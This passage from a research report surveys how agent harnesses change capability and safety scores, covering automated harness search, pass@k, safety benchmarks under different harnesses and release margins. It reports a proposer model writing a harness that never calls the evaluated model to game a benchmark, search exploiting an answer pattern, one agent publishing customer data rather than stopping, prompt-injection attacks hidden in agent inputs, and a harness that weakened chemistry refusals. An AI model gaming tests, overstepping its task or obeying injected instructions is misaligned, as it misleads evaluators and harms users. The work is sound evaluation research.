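The remainder includes the effect of a message the model receives when an edit command hasn't changed any file. The message addresses a problem similar to the failed edits that greatly lowered the scores of Bölük's models, and there is no obvious reason why it would help only on these 48 tasks. The exact split is uncertain, though, because two of the three parts are based on three tasks each.

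Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system, and found a statistically significant gain in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves 32%. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
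| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 combinations, so the 54% depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on automated search. The same method applied only to software repair would have found hardly any overfitting.

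### A perfect score without the model

In ALFWorld, an agent reads descriptions of rooms and carries out chores such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, completed none of the 50 games used in the search with its starting harness and all 50 with the one that Meta-Harness found. The new harness never called the model. The proposer, in this case Opus 4.8, had written an ordinary 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually kept and a fixed procedure for each kind of chore.

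The 100% score therefore reflects what Opus 4.8 knew about ALFWorld and could write down, not any ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B. An evaluator can catch a case this extreme by counting model calls, but testing the harness on new games would not have revealed it. The program still completed 93.3% of the held-out games because they have the same appliances, objects and phrasing.

LiveMath had a subtler flaw. Of the 35 search questions, 21 include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. The option with this statement was always the right answer. Ding and colleagues ran three search systems on this benchmark. They were Meta-Harness, SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written instructions, and AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. All three found the pattern. The held-out questions also have it, so here too the gain partly carried over. With the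 new harness from Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

### Why the remainder is an upper bound

The remainder contains everything the analysis did not remove. Ding and colleagues can switch off only the shortcuts they find, and only if the rest of the harness still works without them. They may miss a preference for a certain kind of answer if it is spread throughout a long prompt. Their overfitting figure is therefore a lower bound, which makes the remainder an upper bound.

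The remainder also includes gains from luck. The search keeps the harness that scores best on a small set of tasks, and switching off shortcuts doesn't remove the tasks that harness solved by chance. On SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.3 points (four tasks) and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 12.5 (six tasks), and the method assigned both gains entirely to the remainder. On 50 held-out tasks, both models did worse with the new harness than with the old one.

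Held-out gains were generally smaller than search-set gains. Excluding ALFWorld, they were smaller in 13 of 15 combinations and less than half as large in eight. Ding and colleagues also tried the standard remedy of choosing the harness by its score on a separate validation set. This raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in six.

Unlike a researcher who wants better harnesses, a safety evaluator should count the part of the gain that comes from extra computation, because an attacker can buy it too. The evaluator should still subtract the part that comes from overfitting, since it won't help anyone with a real task. For Qwen3-4B, that leaves a gain of at most 20.8 points, or ten tasks. Three of those ten needed only another attempt, so an evaluator could have discovered that the model can solve them without any search.

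### Reliability and reach

A gain that remains after this analysis may still come from solving the same tasks more often. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, a study from the chip company FuriosaAI and two universities, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate "elicitation", more frequent success on tasks that the agent could already solve, from "expansion", success on new ones. Most evaluators use "elicitation" more broadly. The researchers ran Meta-Harness with Opus 5 as the proposer, then made 64 or 128 attempts at every test task with the old and new harnesses and compared pass@k.

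If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts and two successes, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks. This uses all ten attempts, so it is less noisy than looking at the first three. It also assumes that the attempts are independent.

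A lead that comes from better reliability shrinks as k grows, while one that comes from new reach partly remains. LawBench, a test in which the model reads a description of a legal case and predicts the criminal charges, is mostly an example of better reliability:

| Agent | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, old harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, new harness | 44.0% | 56% |
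| GPT-OSS-120B, old harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt, the small model in its new harness was 16 points ahead of a model six times its size. The larger model overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Out of 100 cases, the small model solved seven with the new harness that it hadn't solved with the old one, and failed four that it used to solve. Of the 25 points it gained at one attempt, 21 came from cases it could solve with either harness.

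The new harness is a large improvement for a lawyer, who can't easily tell which of 64 predictions is right, but a gain like this adds very little for an attacker who can test all 64 answers.

### How a changed search query made a question answerable

HotpotQA asks questions that require information from two Wikipedia articles. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness let Qwen3-8B search twice, but the second query only restated the question. In 128 attempts, the agent never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto. The new harness used the second query to look up the name found in the first search. The agent then retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

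Zero successes in 128 independent attempts implies a true success rate below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. For practical purposes, the model could not answer the question until a changed query retrieved an article that it was already able to use but had never received.

Kim and colleagues suggest that interactive tasks leave more room for this kind of gain. In LawBench, the case description is fixed, and the harness can only change the instructions and worked examples around it. In an interactive task, each action determines what the agent sees next, so a better action can reveal information that the agent would never have obtained with the old harness, however many times it tried. Keeping Sol's reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3 may have worked similarly, since remembering a rule lets a player reach boards it otherwise wouldn't. The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues didn't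 test it directly, and their interactive and fixed tasks also differ in subject and in the models used.

Even on the interactive tasks, the gains were weakest on hard questions, where a safety evaluator would most want them. Qwen3-8B with a new harness matched or beat the larger Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA's easy questions, but it stayed behind on the hard ones at every number of attempts. At 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard questions with the old harness and 70.7% to 73.2% with the new ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would make the remaining gap only two or three questions. But all 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the larger model on the hard questions. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised single-attempt success from 56.9% to 59.3% but didn't change the share solved within 128 attempts.

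The search worked better on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. With the old harness, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort solved 82.5% of the hard tasks within 128 attempts. The search raised this to between 88.9% and 92.1%, so it did expand the set of tasks the model could solve. An evaluator could also have reached 92.1% by keeping the old harness and raising the reasoning effort to high.

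### Testing new harnesses on unseen tasks

The text-classification harness that did so well on LawBench scored 6 to 11 points below the old harness at 64 attempts when Kim and colleagues tested it on three new datasets. They found one cause by reading the code. The harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels, and one of its prompts allowed several labels in an answer. That prompt suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but the harness also chose it for Banking77, a set of customer messages with exactly one correct label each. When a customer needed a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the agent gave two labels, so its answer was wrong.

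In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measured how well harnesses written by models transfer to unseen ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran the experiment three times with each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each run, the model worked in OpenCode to write a complete harness for playing the games. It then revised the harness twice, each time after seeing how it had done on five development games. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 others that the model hadn't seen during development, for a total of 2,025 evaluations across the 27 runs.

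The two revisions raised the average score on the development games by 8.4 points. On the unseen games, the average rose by 2.8 points, from 24.5% to 27.3%, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4 points. This result is consistent with either a useful gain or no gain. Scores rose in 15 runs and fell in 12.

As in Arjmandi's experiment, the average change is small partly because gains and losses cancel out. When Lehmann and Vahdati tested one finished harness ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise. But when they retested one run with a large gain and one with a large loss, both effects remained, at about +31 and −17 points.

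The models never chose to keep the original harness, although they could have. Picking the version with the best development score in each run would have produced an average gain of 4.5 points on unseen games, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. This rule would have kept the original harness in nine of the 27 runs. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it takes almost no extra work to apply.

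Other searches have also often failed to beat their starting point. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports held-out results for Meta-Harness and a similar system, Self-Harness, in 24 pairings of harness and benchmark. In half of them, the new harness scored below the old one, by about ten points at worst. On ALFWorld, where Ding and colleagues saw perfect scores, *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a score of 64.2% before a search and 65.7% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

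### Using automated search in a safety evaluation

An evaluator with a limited budget can spend it on searching for a better harness or on more attempts with an existing one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at roughly equal cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using AHE as the search system and averaging over three models. When the agents could check their work against the official tests, five attempts with the old harness solved 82.0% of the tasks. Five attempts over the course of the search solved 79.0%, and the best harness it produced solved 69.7% in a single attempt, barely more than the old harness's 67.6%. Without the tests, the model had to choose among its own five answers from the old harness and scored 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the harness found by the search.

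Harness search did better on long games. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ARC-AGI-3, the agent scored 80% higher, in relative terms, when it revised its harness separately for each game than when it spent the same budget refining its play with a fixed harness. They suggest that search pays off when tasks are hard, unfamiliar and give frequent feedback. A long attack on a computer network has some of these features, so repeated attempts alone may not be enough there, but they didn't test one.

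The outcome of a search also depends on which model proposes the changes. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five models improve the same simple harnesses. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the starting harness scored 34%. Claude Opus 5 raised that to between 74% and 78%, depending on the coding harness it worked in, while GPT-5.6 Terra raised it to only 48% to 51%. The same model answered the questions throughout. An evaluator who had used Terra as the proposer would have underestimated how well the answering model could score by about 25 points.

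Much of Opus 5's gain on OfficeQA only brought it up to the level of an existing harness, mini-SWE-agent, which scores 73% without any search. On Terminal-Bench, the best proposer raised the score from 24% to about 45%, while unmodified OpenCode scores 61%. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately chose weak starting harnesses, and found that searches improve weak ones far more than strong ones. So it makes sense for an evaluator to try several good existing harnesses first and start the search from the best. The finished harnesses kept only part of their gain when used with models that hadn't been part of the search, so an evaluator probably has to repeat the search for each new model.

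Writing candidate harnesses costs much less than testing them. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the models' coding work cost about $1,350 at list prices for all 27 runs, and playing the games cost about $16,000. It also costs little for evaluators to keep the old harness in the comparison, hold back tasks from a different source, count the model calls and read the winning code for rules that fit only the test. These checks matter most when a search appears to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, since a program like the one for ALFWorld could otherwise push the score over it. A gain that survives them is strong evidence, because someone could use that harness tomorrow.

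A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself averaged 28.6% on the 20 unseen games at high reasoning effort and 41.9% at the next level up, and none of the six final versions exceeded 54%. Sol scored 95% with the hand-built Schema harness. Even allowing for the Schema team's chance to study the games, an evaluator who had relied only on Lehmann and Vahdati's procedure would probably have underestimated Sol badly. This gap may close as models get better at proposing harnesses. Under the same procedure, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself harnesses that scored between 92.6% and 97.6%.

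## Whether safety scores survive a change of harness

AI companies publish scores for their models' behavior as well as their capabilities. The behavior scores measure, for example, how often a model refuses a dangerous request or agrees with a user who is wrong. They usually come from testing the bare model on one question at a time, so they may no longer apply once a customer puts the model in a harness.

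A harness change can alter a safety score for several reasons. Suppose a tester asks an agent to install a software package whose installation script secretly sends passwords to a stranger, and after a harness change the test stops showing leaks. The agent may no longer be able to install packages. It may still be able to install them but be more inclined to read a script before running it. Or it may still leak passwords, but the test no longer records the leaks. Only the second change helps a customer who needs the package installed safely.

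### Six models in three harnesses

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post from February 2026, describes an experiment on this question. Its author came to AI safety from medicine and borrowed methods from clinical trials. Six models answered the same 2,617 questions directly and in three harnesses:

- In the ReAct harness, the model could use a calculator, a notepad or a text search of the question, for up to five rounds.
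- In the critic harness, a second copy of the model checked the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a last call combined the answers.

The questions came from existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for stereotypes, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set tests whether the model sides with the user's opinions. A fourth set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful. The score is the share of answers that count as safe.

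The experiment produced 62,808 evaluations. In the latest version of the paper, the author keeps 60,112 of them and excludes the other 2,696, mostly because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in place of the intended model.

### Testing for equivalence

The author preregistered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. An equivalence test can show that a harness makes little difference, which an ordinary null result can't. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least 2 points in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. Both are significant if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

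The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, with intervals from −1.2 to −0.3 and from −1.4 to −0.3, respectively. Both drops were statistically significant, but small enough to pass the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points and clearly failed the test.

The author chose 2 points as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model. Whether a 2-point drop is small depends on the starting score. If 98% of a model's answers are safe, that drop doubles the number of unsafe ones.

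The averages also combine quite different effects. This table shows the change from direct answers in each benchmark, rounded to whole points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

Only four of these twelve results pass the equivalence test individually. The critic passes on average partly because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets some of its loss on BBQ.

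The drop in BBQ scores is odd, since the critic's tasks include checking for bias. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, while others don't, and the correct response to those is "unknown". With the critic, the models did slightly better on the unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

A follow-up experiment suggests why. A chain of four calls with neutral instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. With instructions to look hard for bias, the same chain lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2 and 22 points, and raised "unknown" answers to answerable questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. The new instructions made the models warier and so more inclined to answer "unknown", which BBQ counts as a failure when the question is answerable. Someone worried only about prejudice might not mind these errors.

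### One question in two formats

Most of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce came on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which use multiple-choice questions. An invented BBQ-style question shows how this can happen. In the passage, Robert, 78, and Margaret, 24, both rang a computer helpdesk. The question is which of them was bad with computers, and the options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. B is correct because the passage doesn't contain the answer.

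When a model gets this question directly, it can see option B and only has to recognise that it fits. A program then marks the chosen letter. In the open-ended format, the model gets no options and has to think of the answer itself, which is that the passage doesn't say. Another model then judges the written answer.

In the map-reduce harness, the model might split the question into "Are 78-year-olds good with computers?" and "Why do people ring helpdesks?" The prompts for these sub-questions don't include the "not answerable" option. The final prompt contains the full question and all three options, but it also contains two answers that point towards Robert.

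The author traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which began with answer options in the prompt. The options reached only eight of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions. The author then gave the options to every one of these calls and retested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
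| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For most of these models, much of the loss was an artefact of how the harness passed on the question. The February post went further and concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", which doesn't fit the results for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery. The artefact still matters to a customer who runs multiple-choice questions through such a harness, because the answers will be worse, but it is weak evidence that the models have become more prejudiced or less truthful.

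Changing the answer format can move scores without any change of harness. The author gave five models 220 questions in both formats:

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

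The format even changed which model looked least sycophantic. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-5.2 led with 57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended format, Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

These gaps combine the effects of the format and the grader, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model marked the written ones. The model was probably not lenient about everything, because the MMLU score fell, but it could have been lenient about bias and strict about general knowledge. Nobody has checked its marks against human ones. The BBQ gap has also changed a lot between versions. In February it was 16.2 points, because the multiple-choice score was then 83.0%, while the open-ended score was the same as it is now.

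### Opposite effects on different models

The average sycophancy score was only 0.4 points higher with map-reduce than with direct answers, but that average is a poor guide to Opus 4.6 or Llama 4, whose scores changed much more and in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% of answers with map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points.

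One possible explanation is that the models copied different amounts of the user's self-description into their sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in about half the cases, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Llama 4 resisted the user 35.8% of the time when it left them out and 12.4% when it included them. The author looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and a model may mention the user's politics on the questions where it is most likely to agree anyway.

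### When only the measurement differs

The idea for the experiment came from a joint exercise by government testers. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at first differed by more than 5 points. The institutes compared code and transcripts and found that they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

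An extraction error affects only the measurement, because the model has already given its answer, whereas a length limit can stop the model before it reaches one. The institutes also differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team scored 73.3 with basic instructions, while the American team scored 82.7 after tuning its prompt and having the model reason step by step. That gap reflects a difference in elicitation, so debugging would not remove it.

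The map-reduce study also had an extraction error. In a side test of commercial harnesses, the scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for the letter of an answer option, which produced an apparent gap of 48 points between two harnesses. Fixing the program reduced the gap to 15 points. The author found the error by reading the raw answers next to their scores, after elaborate statistical checks had missed it.

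Small changes of wording might also affect a safety score. A team on an AI safety training course spent five days testing 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, with prompts reworded in 26 ways. The results were noisy. Stronger models weren't consistently less affected, and bigger changes of wording didn't consistently have bigger effects. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. But the team used only two or three basic prompts per test, so the results are weak evidence of how much rewording would matter on a full benchmark.

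### Agents with real tools

The map-reduce experiment used short questions, and its ReAct harness let the models do little more than search the question's own text. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The experiment's finding that ReAct hardly matters on average therefore can't be extended to an agent that edits files or sends messages. UK AISI reports that a later joint exercise on agents found lower safety rates than the institutes' earlier tests of conversations, though the dataset was small and the tasks differed.

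Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *V³AST-Bench*. They ran 11 models in up to five real coding harnesses. Each of their 212 tasks contains a danger, such as a package that steals passwords, and is paired with a harmless task that needs similar skills. As a check on ability, they counted a dangerous task only if the agent completed its harmless pair in all four attempts. To reduce recording errors, they looked for harm in server logs and files instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did.

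GLM-5.3 had the same ability score in mini-SWE-agent and Codex, passing 96.2% of the twins in each. But it did harm at least once in four attempts on 28.4% of the counted tasks in mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in Codex.

Feng and colleagues suspect that Codex's instructions lead to more harm because they tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one Codex run, the model Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but concluded that the harness's rules didn't allow it to stop and published the data. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. The explanation is plausible for GLM-5.3 but doesn't hold generally. Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 24.3% of tasks in Codex and 33.3% in Claude Code, and Kimi K3's rate was only 4 percentage points higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent.

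The twins also don't completely separate ability from inclination. One agent suspected a program and tested it on copied files in what it called a sandbox, but the program could still write to the real folder and left ten junk files there. The agent was inclined to be careful but didn't know how to contain the program.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the material that agents had to work with. The attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot, although the agent completed more than 90% of its ordinary tasks in both. Of the four models tested in every harness, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses.

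Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to models, both alone and in five scientific harnesses. With three tries per request, GPT-5.2 complied at least once with 2% of the requests when run alone and 72% in a harness called DrugAgent. In another harness, STELLA, its rate didn't change. The newer GPT-6 Luna complied no more often in any of the five harnesses than alone. The experiment doesn't show which part of DrugAgent weakened GPT-5.2's refusals.

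All three studies swapped whole harnesses, so none isolates the effect of a single setting such as memory or the token budget. Feng and colleagues also turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, and those checks might have prevented some of the harm.

The tasks were also short. In V³AST-Bench, agents took about 15 turns on average, and half the runs finished in about three minutes. An agent that works for hours may go through compaction many times. A summary could drop a user's warning not to touch certain files, just as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped what the model had learned early in a game. None of these experiments tested whether agents still respect such a warning after hours of work.

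## How much later improvement should a release decision allow for?

Even an evaluator who tests an agent with the best harness available has to leave a safety margin for better harnesses that people will build later. With a margin of m points, an agent that scores s passes only if s + m is below the danger threshold T. METR says the margin should cover improvements that the developer may make before the next evaluation and those that malicious or reckless outsiders may make, particularly if someone steals the weights. Researchers have been trying since 2023 to measure such improvements, and their results would justify margins from a few points to well over twenty.

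### Improvements measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in terms of training computation rather than points, so that they could compare improvements on tests with little in common, such as a mathematics exam and a general-knowledge quiz. For each improvement, they asked how much more computation a developer would have had to use in training to raise the score by the same amount. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain.

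Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and 55% once it has a new tool. If a model of the same family needs 5C of training compute to reach 55% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5C/C = 5.

One real case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Its makers fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

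Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But Toolformer's makers changed its weights, so theirs wasn't a runtime modification. Davidson and colleagues had enough data to estimate the gain from three methods that leave the weights alone:

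| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| An agent harness called LATS | More than 10 on one coding benchmark | About 80 times as much |

These methods need no training, but they make each answer more expensive. The added expense does little to stop an attacker who needs only one good answer.

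The figures come from 2023, and some of the gains are no longer available. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so a prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking probably adds much less than it did. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other papers, often the ones that introduced the methods. Researchers tend to introduce a method on tests where it works. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative as a group.

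An evaluator has to convert a compute-equivalent gain into points before adding it to a test score. If scores on a test rise by 5 points with each doubling of training compute, a gain of 5, equivalent to five times the training compute, is worth log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about 12 points. A gain of 20 is worth about 22 points. On a test where each doubling adds only 1 point, the same gains are worth about 2 and 4 points. The evaluator therefore needs to know how scores on the dangerous-capability test change with training compute before using a survey of compute-equivalent gains to set a margin.

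### METR's work on GPT-4 agents

In 2024 METR measured the gains in percentage points on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website and using a browser to answer hard science questions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text solved 5% of them in a basic harness with two tools. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30% in the same harness.

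METR then improved the harness in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The score rose to 38%, an 8-point gain that wasn't statistically significant despite METR's considerable effort.

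METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But the experiment is weaker evidence for a small margin than it looks, because METR puts the uncertainty in each score at about 6 points either way. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison might give a narrower range. Even then, the measured gain of 8 points would be the middle of the range, and an evaluator who used it as the margin could allow for too little improvement.

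The tasks may also have made the gain smaller. They allowed only one submission, which ruled out harnesses that learn from feedback on earlier answers. They also weren't dangerous, and METR suggests that developers may have left more room for easy improvements on dangerous ones. Other choices probably made the gains look bigger. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is a low starting point, and it chose tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents.

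Two popular open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model. An outside harness can lower a score as well as raise it, and an evaluator who started with one of these two would have needed a bigger margin for later improvement.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler harnesses

AI companies have put far more work into their coding products than METR could put into its own harnesses, so METR may underestimate their models. In February 2026 METR checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is a METR harness in which copies of the model advise on each step, propose actions and rate them.

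METR compared the agents' time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. It used a bootstrap, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed Claude Code's result.

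The transcripts suggest why the commercial harnesses had no advantage. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus sometimes followed its original plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people normally use these products interactively and check the work, whereas its test tasks run unattended. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who corrects the agent as it works, which would be closer to normal use.

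It also compares finished, general-purpose harnesses. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that switching to a well-known product wouldn't have changed these two models' results much. The comparison doesn't show whether a skilled person could build a much better harness for one kind of attack.

### What an attacker gained for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how an attacker could improve an AI agent on a small budget. The imagined attacker had an open-weight Qwen model and 8 GPU-hours of computation, costing less than $36, but no help from experts or stronger models. Within that budget, the attacker could let the agent try more often or for longer, have it revise its own instructions and way of working, or retrain the model on its own successes.

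The agent worked on 36 security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Its success rate on a single attempt was initially 58%, and the attacker raised it by more than 40%. That gain is relative, so the new rate is at least 58% × 1.4 ≈ 81%, a rise of at least 23 percentage points.

METR's 8 points and this gain of 23 or more aren't as contradictory as they seem. METR's agents had one chance to submit an answer. In a security puzzle, the agent knows at once whether it has found the hidden text, so the attacker can discard failures and try again. If each attempt at any puzzle had an independent 58% chance of success, two attempts per puzzle would solve 1 − 0.42² ≈ 82% of them. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so more attempts would be needed, but repeated attempts could still explain much of the gain. An evaluator who already reports pass@10 has counted the part of the gain that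 comes from repeated attempts and shouldn't add it again as margin.

The agent did better when it revised its instructions after each failure than when it simply tried again, so even pass@k with a large k underestimates what this attacker could do. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has. This resembles AISI's search for a minimum informative token budget, extended to repeated attempts.

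The attacker's advantage also depends on the target. Someone trying to break into a file on their own computer can restart as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found larger gains where the attacker could start over, and they argue for assessing the risk of each situation separately. A single margin for "cybersecurity" would be too small for the first or too large for the second.

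| Change | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | 25 | 500% |
| METR's harness work on GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 8 | 27% |
| Attacker with 8 GPU-hours | 58% | At least 81% | At least 23 | At least 40% |

The first and third rows show similar gains in points but very different relative gains, because GPT-4 started near zero. The first row also involves changing the model's weights, as do some of the attacker's options in the third. Only METR's harness work comes close to a pure runtime modification, though it used a second model with its own training.

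### A six-month forecast in a real assessment

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of an assessment that includes a margin. METR asked whether this model, or others OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the model, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

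METR then projected the horizon forward in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the current horizon and for the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving.
2. It extended each of these trends into the future, starting 60 days before the present, in case OpenAI had already had a model this good for two months.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded.

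The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. By a rough calculation, growth over the about seven months between the shifted starting date and April explains part of the increase. The horizon would reach 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or about 9 hours if it doubled every four months, as the more recent trend suggested. Uncertainty about the trend and the current horizon accounts for the rest.

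METR judged that most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a time horizon below 20 hours, and that an agent at that level would still be too weak for the two dangers it was considering. It argued that agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests. For example, some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when running a vending machine. The 20-hour figure is an upper limit on the forecast, and METR didn't say at what horizon the dangers would begin.

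Several choices about the measurement moved the starting point:

| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
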